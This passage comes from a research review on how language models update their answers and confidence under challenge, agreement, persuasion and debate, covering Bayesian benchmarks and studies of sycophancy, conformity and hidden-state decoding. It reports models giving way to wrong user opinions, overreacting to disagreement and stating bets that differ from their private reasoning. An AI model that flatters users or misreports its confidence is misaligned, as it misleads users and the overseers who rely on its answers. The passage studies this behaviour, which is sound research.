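Tran had decided in advance that a repair rate of 15% would count against the claim, and no message without an answer reached it under the registered scoring method. A later run with about 300 errors per model ruled out a true rate of 15% for everything except the open prompt. Mistral's 72% is too high because the automatic scoring accepted replies that mentioned the right answer but rejected it. The figure fell to 55% when another model read the replies.

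The fresh chat's failure is not very informative. The models always chose their most likely tokens, so asking the original question in a new chat should produce nearly the same answer. Dutta and colleagues chose questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then tried to argue it into a false answer. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 300 of 313 such questions. When asked these again, it answered 8% correctly in the same conversation and 89% in a fresh one. A fresh chat mostly restores the first answer, so it helps if pressure caused the error but not if the model was wrong from the start.

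Restoring the first answer can also discard a valid correction. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy of asking the question twice in fresh chats whenever the model changed its answer, and keeping the result only if the two answers agreed. This cut persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set where the user's correction was right, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none.

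Letting the model abstain gave more mixed results than Tran's repair rates suggest. When Qwen2.5-7B could reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, it repaired none of the persistent errors but abstained on 94% of them. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice. If it didn't change its answers to the other 38%, about 90% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 58% before. But it answered only about a quarter of the questions.

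Retrieved evidence repaired errors mainly when it contained the right answer. Tran ranked sentences from TriviaQA's source documents with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and showed each model the top one. This sentence repaired 22% to 27% of persistent errors. Across four models, it repaired 90 of 111 errors when it contained the right answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on previously stable correct answers from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

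Tran therefore suggests checking that evidence contains the answer before using it to correct a model. In a test of whole retrieval systems, a filter that used the known right answer reduced harm on TriviaQA and kept most of the repairs. But a deployed system doesn't have the right answer to check against. When Tran replaced that filter with one that looked for the model's own answer, the new filter repaired only 2% to 12% of errors.

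## How far a challenge should move confidence, and how far it does

Disagreement can be evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model can be right to lose some confidence when challenged. To judge whether it lost too much, researchers need to know how much it should have lost. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, if they know the model's confidence in its first answer and the reliability of whoever disagrees.

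### What Bayes' rule requires

Take a question with two possible answers. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and r the probability that an adviser is right, and assume that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. If the adviser disagrees, then either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability p(1 − r), or the adviser is right and the model wrong, which has probability (1 − p)r. Confidence in the first answer should become

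p(1 − r) / [ p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r ].

With p = 0.80 and r = 0.70, this is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If the adviser agrees, the figure is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

The justified fall of 0.17 is larger than the justified rise of 0.10, so a model that reacts more to disagreement than to agreement isn't necessarily biased. Under the same rule, the model should switch answers only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its original answer. Disagreement from an adviser who is right 90% of the time should lower the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.31, while disagreement from one who is right half the time should leave it unchanged.

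With more than two options, a supplied answer carries more information, because a mistaken adviser could have named any of several wrong answers. With four options and errors spread evenly among them, the same 70% adviser should lower the model's confidence in its own answer from 0.80 to 0.57 and raise its confidence in the adviser's answer from 0.07 to 0.33. This partly justifies models' general tendency to react more to a supplied answer than to a challenge that names no alternative.

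"Are you sure?" comes with no stated accuracy, so how far it should move confidence depends on how much more often users ask it after wrong answers than after right ones. If they ask equally often after both, confidence should not change. If they ask after 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a confidence of 0.80 should fall to 0.67. Experimenters usually send the challenge whether or not the answer was right, so it carries no information about correctness, but the model cannot detect this.

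A reversal after an empty challenge doesn't prove that a model is irrational. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) concludes from such reversals only that a first answer, or a confidence report collected separately, doesn't establish that the model had a settled belief. Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates, not as a description of how models work, since real conversations rarely supply the numbers it needs.

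### Advice with a stated accuracy

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Gemma 3 12B. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, one correct and the other 50% higher or lower. It was right about three-quarters of the time. The researchers calculated its confidence from the temperature-scaled logits of the two option letters.

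In the second turn, the researchers told Gemma that another language model, a fictitious adviser, had answered the same question. They gave the adviser's accuracy and invited Gemma to change its answer. The adviser agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out, and its stated accuracy took one of six values from 50% to 100%. The transcript either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma saw 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting versions. Researchers have also tried hiding the first answer in groups of agents, but this wouldn't work with people, who would remember what they had said.

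Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. With its first answer visible, Gemma changed its answer only when the adviser disagreed.

Gemma did respond to the adviser's accuracy and to its own first-answer confidence, as Bayes' rule requires, but it set the bar for keeping its answer far too high. With the first answer hidden and a disagreeing adviser, the switch rate dropped sharply at a particular level of confidence:

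| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal observer keeps its answer | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, but when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its confidence in its own was above 0.77.

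Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change an ideal Bayesian observer would have made. With the first answer hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for disagreement and 1.095 for agreement. In the worked example, a fall 2.58 times the ideal size would take confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 instead of 0.63, and would be enough to reverse the answer.

The difference between the two ratios comes partly from how they are calculated. Starting from 0.80, agreement can raise confidence by at most 0.20, which is 1.9 times the ideal rise if the adviser is right 70% of the time. Disagreement from the same adviser can lower it by up to 0.80, or 4.8 times the ideal fall. The ratio also becomes very large when the ideal change is close to zero. The ratios are therefore good evidence that Gemma overreacted to disagreement, but weaker evidence that it treated agreement correctly.

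The prompt included the statement that the adviser's answer "has a 70% chance of being correct", which may have encouraged the overreaction. Taken literally, this leaves 0.30 for the model's own answer, whatever its earlier confidence, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.30 is about three times the ideal one. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because on the same literal reading, agreement from this adviser would lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.70, and in the experiment agreement raised it.

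### When two errors cancel

A simpler score is the average difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal figure. Positive values mean overconfidence and negative values underconfidence:

| Adviser | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer blanked out | Hidden | +0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Answer blanked out | Visible | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
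| Agrees | Hidden | +0.051 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Visible | +0.090 | +0.069 | +0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |

With the first answer hidden, disagreement left all three models' confidence about 0.3 below the ideal. For GPT-4o, about half of that shortfall appeared even without advice, so a second turn alone disturbed its calibration. Gemma 3 12B had almost no error without advice, which suggests that the temperature fitted on its first answers still held at the second turn, at least when no advice was given.

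In an ordinary chat the model can see its earlier answer, so the visible rows are the closer guide. In those rows, the two Gemma models' confidence ended slightly above the ideal after disagreement, because the boost from seeing their own answer roughly offset the overreaction to the adviser. After correcting for that boost, Kumaran and colleagues still found that Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice twice the weight it deserved. GPT-4o's confidence ended 0.25 below the ideal, and it switched answers in 83.8% of cases, nearly as often as when its first answer was hidden (87.9%). Whether a challenge leaves a model underconfident therefore depends on which of the two errors is larger, and this differs between models.

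### The pull of the model's own answer

The first of these errors is choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had studied it in models that evaluate options, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 0.21. Seeing the answer letter gave Gemma no new information about the city, because the model's own probabilities had produced that letter.

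Three further tests narrowed down the cause:

- The model might simply copy the earlier letter. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. It changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still reading the question.
- Text in the conversation might outweigh knowledge stored during training. The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the answer were in the conversation. The bias remained, with switch rates of 33.2% when the answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.
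- The model might stick to any earlier answer. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, the bias disappeared, with rates of 31.3% hidden and 33.2% visible.

The last result is the most informative, because the same kind of answer in the same conversation did not bias the model when it was someone else's. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. A less psychological explanation would also fit, since a model trained on dialogues in which speakers tend to stand by their answers would learn to do the same.

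### How widely the results hold

The boost from a visible answer appeared in Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The overreaction in confidence appeared in the first three, with ratios for disagreement of 2.58, 3.40 and 2.44. OpenAI did not provide logits for o1-preview, so the researchers could measure only its switch rate, which was 42.6% with the answer hidden and 18.1% with it visible. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow advice sensibly, switching more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%).

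Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's responses on a four-option version of SimpleQA. The statistical model predicted final confidence and changes of answer from Gemma's confidence in its first answer, the advice, and whether the first answer was visible. It also predicted Gemma's behaviour well on multiple-choice maths problems, so the same factors matter in factual recall and in reasoning. This doesn't show that Gemma overreacts by the same amount in both. A version of the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

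More recent commercial models also respond to stated accuracy. Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models adopted a wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, including when they had already answered before seeing the claim. The study measured how often the models switched answers, not how confident they were, so its results don't show whether these models still overreact.

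Kumaran and colleagues measured the overreaction in the model's token probabilities and didn't ask it how sure it was, so the overreaction can't be only a polite concession in stated confidence. But those were the probabilities of the letter after "My final answer is:", which also determine the model's answer, so they don't necessarily reflect a revised estimate of the latitude.

### Giving way without measured uncertainty

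If models give way more when they are less sure, some of what looks like sycophancy may be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two with a method they call MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation). They first asked each ten-option question many times at a temperature of 1, drawing 100 answers from open-weight models and 50 from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. From the share p(a) of samples that chose each option a, they computed the entropy

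H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

If every sample gives the same answer, the entropy H is 0. A 90–10 split between two answers gives 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit.

Next they cut the question to four options, the correct one and three random wrong ones. After the model chose, they offered a further wrong option with a mild message, "Consider this alternative option", and asked it to decide between its own answer and the new one. These are the switch rates for two of the seven models:

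| Questions | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H > 0 | Llama 3.3 70B, H = 0 | Llama 3.3 70B, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 10.0% | 53.6% |

Both models switched answers more often when their sampled answers had varied, and Llama did so about twice as often or more on every question set. On medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 switched at almost the same rate whether or not its samples had varied. The economics comparison includes few uncertain questions, about 30 for GPT-5.4 and 35 for Llama, judging from the published averages.

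Guo and colleagues call switching answers at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training. Their finding that uncertainty matters is convincing, but the experiment can't show that this switching is purely sycophantic.

A model can give the same answer in every sample, for an entropy of zero, and still be uncertain. If it had a 3% chance of giving some other answer, 100 samples would still all agree about 5% of the time. Token probabilities can also be too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, which Guo and colleagues also tested, needed a temperature of 2.5 for its confidence to match its accuracy on latitudes. If its preferred answer led the only serious rival by 5 logits, it would give that answer 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 100 samples would all agree about half the time. At 2.5, the same lead corresponds to a confidence of 88%.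 The right temperature may differ for medical questions.

Identical samples also don't show that a model knows the answer. Repeated sampling measures a model's self-confidence, and MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that even a very capable model can be confidently wrong. MUSE measured entropy with all ten options and then removed six, so if a model always chose the same wrong option, there was a two-in-three chance that this option was missing from the shortened list. The model then had to pick a second choice, about which it may have been quite unsure, but MUSE still counted the model as certain.

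The same problem affects a follow-up in which the user suggested the wrong option that the model had sampled most often. Switch rates rose, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the suggestion being more plausible. But whenever the model's usual answer was wrong, the suggestion was that same answer, so switching to it would be a return to the model's own view rather than deference to the user.

The mild message also contains no view for the model to defer to, since it only adds a new option and prompts the model to decide again. More assertive messages ("I believe the correct answer is...") and messages citing an attending physician or a panel of economists generally raised the switch rate further, which is better evidence that models respond to who is speaking. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare models before and after instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show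 where the behaviour comes from.

### Equal confidence, different resistance

Another difficulty for MUSE is that two answers can have the same probability but differ in how easily a challenge should move them, or how easily it does. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses. If both started with no view about the coin's bias, they should both give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

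In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this resistance in nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave the models evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and calculated how many new observations the old evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists every outcome or gives only the totals. Across the models, a full list of 64 tosses was worth between 20 and 53 observations, and a summary of the same tosses was worth between 9 and 151. Larger models were no closer to the ideal. When a reasoning step first wrote the totals into the conversation, both the list and the summary were worth between 58 and 67 observations.

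In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) report a related result for factual statements rather than coin tosses, in 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used probes to estimate the probability a model gives to a statement, both alone and after "Given x", where x is another statement the model doesn't reject. A statement's stability is the share of the added statements that leave its probability above the model's threshold for belief. "Oslo is in Norway" would be less stable in a model that also found "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

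In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, repeated challenges moved less stable statements more, on average, than more stable statements with similar probabilities. This count doesn't show how large the difference was, but it is a reason to expect that some questions MUSE classes as certain have robust answers and others have fragile ones.

### A view from the user or from someone else

Outside controlled experiments, nobody knows how reliable a user is. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the effect of a view when the user holds it and when a third party does. It uses stated probabilities on questions that involve uncertainty or judgement, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is morally acceptable.

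For each case they ask the model for the probability of an outcome X, for the probability of some piece of evidence E if X is true and if it is false, and for the probability of X given E. The first three answers determine what the fourth should be:

P*(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) / [ P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|¬X) (1 − P(X)) ]

Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.5, and gives E a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. To be consistent, it should give X a probability of 0.67 given E. The model then estimates that probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party who believes X, and with the user saying "I believe X". If its estimates are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85, its errors relative to 0.67 are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.18.

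Atwell and colleagues measure the shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so that changes near 0 or 1 count properly. These are the average shifts towards the stated view when they asked for a probability directly:

| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
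| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

All six models moved further when the view was the user's than when it was someone else's, but the size of the difference varied widely. The extra shift would raise a probability of 0.70 to 0.81 for Llama 3.2 3B, but to less than 0.72 for GPT-4o mini. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement came from being told that someone held the view, regardless of who. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

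The third-party control assumes that a user's opinion is worth no more than a stranger's. That may be wrong when the user knows the situation first-hand, so some of the extra shift may be justified. The formula has a related limitation, because it includes the evidence E but gives the opinion itself no weight.

Stating the user's view had little effect on overall consistency with Bayes' rule. The typical error (the root-mean-square gap between the stated and consistent probabilities) changed by between −0.03 and +0.06, and it was already large without any opinion, from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Atwell and colleagues stress that the user's view increased the error when the model's estimate was already too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. The increase was inevitable because they looked at cases where the estimate rose, and raising an estimate that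 is already too high must increase its error. The reduction does support their warning that sycophancy can bring a model closer to the right figure for the wrong reason.

*Pander Score* (2026) uses only factual propositions on which users are very unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks. Almost any shift towards the user's view is therefore unwarranted, so there is no need to estimate how much weight a user's opinion deserves. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it excludes cases where the challenge may be good evidence and the model should shift towards the user's view, such as when a doctor disagrees about a patient.

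## Confidence when others agree or the exchange goes on

Agreement is evidence for an answer only if the source could have disagreed. On a two-option question, agreement from an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time should raise confidence from 0.80 to about 0.90. If the adviser instead copies the model's answer half the time, it agrees 85% of the time when the model is right and 65% of the time when it is wrong, so its agreement should raise confidence only to 0.84. Agreement from an adviser that always copies should not change confidence, and neither should a user's second "Yes, that's correct."

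*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take ease as a sign of truth. A language model's sequence likelihood can also rise when it repeats an answer, but that need not involve any judgement of truth.

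### When models converge

In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, discussed 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, gave an answer and a confidence figure. The other looked for flaws in the answer. If it agreed, the discussion ended. Otherwise, the two exchanged arguments for up to two more turns.

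When the second model accepted the first model's answer immediately, it stated very high confidence even if the first model had not. A model that switched to its opponent's answer often became more confident in it than it had been in its own, while a model that defended its answer showed no loss of confidence. This pattern fits the commitment account. The confidence figures are probably too high, because the prompt told the first model to be confident.

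Some of the added confidence was justified. Discussion raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%, and when the models changed their answers, they corrected far more errors than they introduced. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with confidence above 90% and the discussion corrected it.

But the models were not independent. Their initial accuracies on the hardest questions were 71.5% and 67.9%, so independent answers would have matched about 58% of the time. The models agreed immediately on about three-quarters of these questions. They may have agreed more often because they share errors, as both descend from Alibaba's Qwen family, or because the second model had read the first one's answer. Either way, their agreement deserved less weight than agreement between equally accurate independent models.

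*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested an even less independent source, teams of ten copies of the same model. Over three rounds, each copy either read its peers' answers, reasoning and stated confidence, or revised its own answer alone, or read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table shows the final round on hard arithmetic (GSM-Hard) and exam questions (MMLU-Hard). The "gap" is the average confidence of copies with right answers minus the average for copies with wrong answers, in percentage points.

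| Questions | Model | Confidence, alone | Confidence, with peers | Gap, alone | Gap, with peers | Gap, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7% | 97.9% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 97.9% | 98.1% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 95.1% | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
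| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 84.7% | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that conformity inflates confidence and makes it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for inflation is weak. Reading peers' responses raised average confidence by at most 1.6 points and lowered it in one case, perhaps because it was already close to 100%. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank in all six cases, but unrelated text shrank it at least as much in four of them, so the cause may be extra text in the prompt rather than agreement.

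Agreement among the copies was more misleading than their stated confidence. On the exam questions, the share of Qwen2.5-7B copies giving the most common answer rose from 81.7% when they worked alone to 90.1% when they read each other's answers, while the accuracy of that answer fell from 66.7% to 60.7%. An overseer who uses agreement among samples as a confidence score should therefore collect the samples before the models see each other's answers. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly reports that the gains from debate between models often come more from combining their answers than from the exchange.

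### Arguing for one side

In those discussions the models could settle on a shared answer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, instead assigned opposite sides of a policy motion to two models, drawn from ten that included OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each of three speeches, each debater bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. There were 60 debates in each condition:

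| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Identical copies, bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Half of all debaters win, so the average bet should be 50. The average closing bet was 83.3, which is 33 points too high. Only one side can win a debate, so both debaters can't have a 75% chance, and Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of bets logically impossible. That is slightly too strong for a single debate, because each debater bet without seeing its opponent's latest speech, and two well-calibrated debaters with different information could both bet above 50.

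The rise in confidence during a debate may have more to do with models arguing for their own side than with the opponent's arguments. The rebuttal prompt required sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and models placed their bets after writing them. When the prompt also told models to consider why the opponent could win, the average bet rose by only 3.1 points, from 67.0 to 70.1. In another variant, bets rose by 6.7 points among copies told they faced a highly skilled debater and by 11.1 among copies told they were equally matched.

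The 50% condition looks like the clearest case of confidence rising without evidence, but the models differed widely. o3-mini started and ended at exactly 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 36 to 54 and Qwen-Max from 43 to 62, together accounting for half of the average rise. Much of their rise brought them closer to 50.

The researchers also compared each bet with the private reasoning the model wrote beside it. Between 40% and 50% of these notes contained a numerical estimate. Among those, the bet disagreed with the note in 9.4% of cases when the opponents were different models and 20.4% when they were identical copies that could see each other's bets. When bets were visible, most mismatches were bets above the private estimate. This might suggest bluffing, although the average opening bet was almost the same whether or not the opponent could see it (63.5 and 64.1). The model generates both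 the note and the bet as text, so a mismatch between them isn't evidence of a hidden probability. The bets also measure confidence in winning from an assigned side rather than belief in the motion.

Token probabilities also differ between debaters with different roles. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), one agent built a case and another criticised it. Through the middle of the responses, the first agent gave its own words probabilities about 0.05 higher than the second gave its own. These are averages over whole arguments, so the difference could simply mean that supportive prose is more predictable.

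### Repeated persuasion, and the effect of asking

Stated confidence rose while models argued their own side, but it can fall when they hear only arguments against it. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models of wrong answers to yes/no questions on general knowledge, medicine and whether a message was hateful, over up to four rounds. After each round they asked the question separately and kept this check out of the conversation so that it could not influence later rounds.

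In one version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Among answers that eventually changed, the average rating started at 4.2 and fell each round until the change. Answers that changed earlier tended to start with lower ratings. Answers that never changed kept high ratings, so the number of turns can't explain the whole decline. The commitment account predicts this decline before a change of answer. Huang and colleagues suggest using it as an early warning, but group averages don't show how many changes a threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The warning would also come too late for most of Llama 3.2 3B's changes, since 82.5% of them came after the first persuasive message.

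Asking for the rating also changed how often the models gave way. Huang and colleagues score robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model went from right to wrong within four rounds. Averaged over the persuasion methods, asking for confidence reduced robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The effect varied enormously, as these results with the standard appeals show:

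| Model | Questions | Robustness, not asked | Robustness, asked for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Hateful messages | 88.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hateful messages | 61.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Medicine | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hateful messages | 4.7 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Medicine | 4.7 | 28.1 |

Some of the apparent gains may come from how the robustness score is calculated. A question the model gets wrong at the start counts as robust because the answer can't go from right to wrong. If asking for confidence lowered a model's initial accuracy, its robustness score would tend to rise.

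The researchers had expected the opposite result, because people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. They suggest that asking for a rating may expose uncertainty or that producing one may interfere with the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since asking for a rating also changes the format of the reply.

Asking a model to state its confidence can therefore change the behaviour an overseer wants to measure. A rating collected in a separate copy of the conversation can't affect later turns in the original. But the request may still change the answer given alongside it, as it may have done in these checks, and the rating then applies to an answer the model might not have given otherwise. Reading token probabilities avoids this problem because it adds no text to the conversation. Huang and colleagues read the first token's probability in their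 checks, but used it to decide whether the answer was yes or no, not as a second measure of confidence.

### New information or just another turn

Rising confidence is appropriate when a conversation supplies evidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* tests this with fixed transcripts that reveal one clue at a time, such as a game in which the model guesses a city. The researchers expect confidence to be monotonic, meaning that it should rise as clues accumulate. They score this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns:

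τ = (pairs where confidence rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs

If confidence over four turns is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A second score, InfoECE, groups turns by their relative position in the conversation and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Perfect monotonicity is too strict a standard for confidence in the current answer. If a model has 80% confidence in an inland city and is then told that the city has a seaport, it should change its guess and may reasonably have less confidence in the new one. It also matters whether confidence is measured for the current guess or the correct answer. When Llama-3.1-70B played the city game, agreement among its samples had a τ of only 0.03 for its current guess, but 0.63 for the correct city.

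The researchers propose a signal called P(Sufficient). It resembles P(True), but asks whether the information so far is enough to establish that the answer is the only correct one. If the clues are "Asia", "inland", "tropical" and "Southeast Asia", a guess of Bogor may be right, but many other cities fit, so P(Sufficient) should be low. On the city game with Llama-3.1-70B, it did far better than the alternatives:

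| Signal | InfoECE | τ, current guess |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 |

P(Sufficient) had a smaller advantage elsewhere. With Qwen2.5-72B on twenty questions, its InfoECE was 0.46, compared with 0.48 for stated confidence. P(Sufficient) also measures something different from correctness, since a lucky guess should score low. It suits the city game partly because early guesses are usually wrong.

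To separate information from turn count, the researchers replaced a real clue with filler, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." A good signal should rise after the clue and stay flat after the filler. The table gives the change in each signal on the city game, in percentage points:

| Model | Stated: filler, clue | P(True): filler, clue | P(Sufficient): filler, clue |
|---|---|---|---|
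| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.7, −0.2 | +11.8, +9.7 | +1.7, +9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +2.4, +12.5 | −0.0, +7.0 | −11.3, +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1, −9.3 | −3.8, +10.3 | −21.3, +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −3.3, +6.4 | +14.6, +29.3 | −11.8, −13.0 |

P(True) rose more after filler than after a clue in the smaller Llama model, which is the clearest case here of confidence growing without evidence. P(Sufficient) separates clues from filler well in three models but not in Qwen2.5-72B, where a real clue lowered it slightly more than filler did. P(Sufficient) also fell sharply after filler, which is odd because an empty turn doesn't make the earlier clues any less sufficient. The model may be reacting to the poor quality of the latest hint.

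### Both signals under agreement

There is little direct evidence on how agreement affects both stated confidence and token-based signals. Several studies measured only stated confidence (Prasad and Nguyen; Vamosi; Bertalanič and Fortuna; Huang and colleagues). The clue experiments compare the two on the same turns, but they don't include a user who endorses an answer. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with an agreeing adviser measured only token probabilities.

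In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 0.10 after agreement, while its sequence likelihood rose. The fall is hard to attribute to agreement, because stated confidence fell by the same amount when the user asked again and told the model to change its answer only if it was sure. The shorter request "Again, briefly." lowered it by only 0.01. Agreement therefore seems to lower stated confidence when compared with the shorter request, but not when compared with the longer one.

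## What hidden states show when a model gives way

When a user gets a model to change its answer from "Neptune" to "Uranus", the new answer doesn't show whether any trace of the old one remains in the model. Tran's frozen probe can't show this either, because its score tends to follow whichever answer the model keeps. Other researchers have tried to decode the hidden state at the point where the model begins its new answer.

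### Decoding a layer before the last

A model updates each token's hidden state layer by layer. After the last layer, it normalises the result and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer. For the hidden state h at layer ℓ,

p_ℓ = softmax( W · norm(h_ℓ) )

estimates which token the model would produce if it stopped there. The lens detects only information that the layer already stores in the format the last layer uses.

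Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to exam questions. Seven open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then followed the preference through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling the logit l of each option x:

score(x) = (l_x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

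When the user gave an opinion, the correct and suggested options had similar scores in Llama up to about layer 10. They separated between layers 16 and 19, and the suggested option dominated from about layer 19. Without the opinion, the correct option pulled ahead over the same layers. With the opinion, it never gained a strong lead, so the opinion seems to stop the correct preference from forming, as Wang and colleagues note, rather than override it later.

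The score shows the order of the options better than the strength of the preference. Logits of 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0 give scores of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and logits a hundred times smaller give the same scores.

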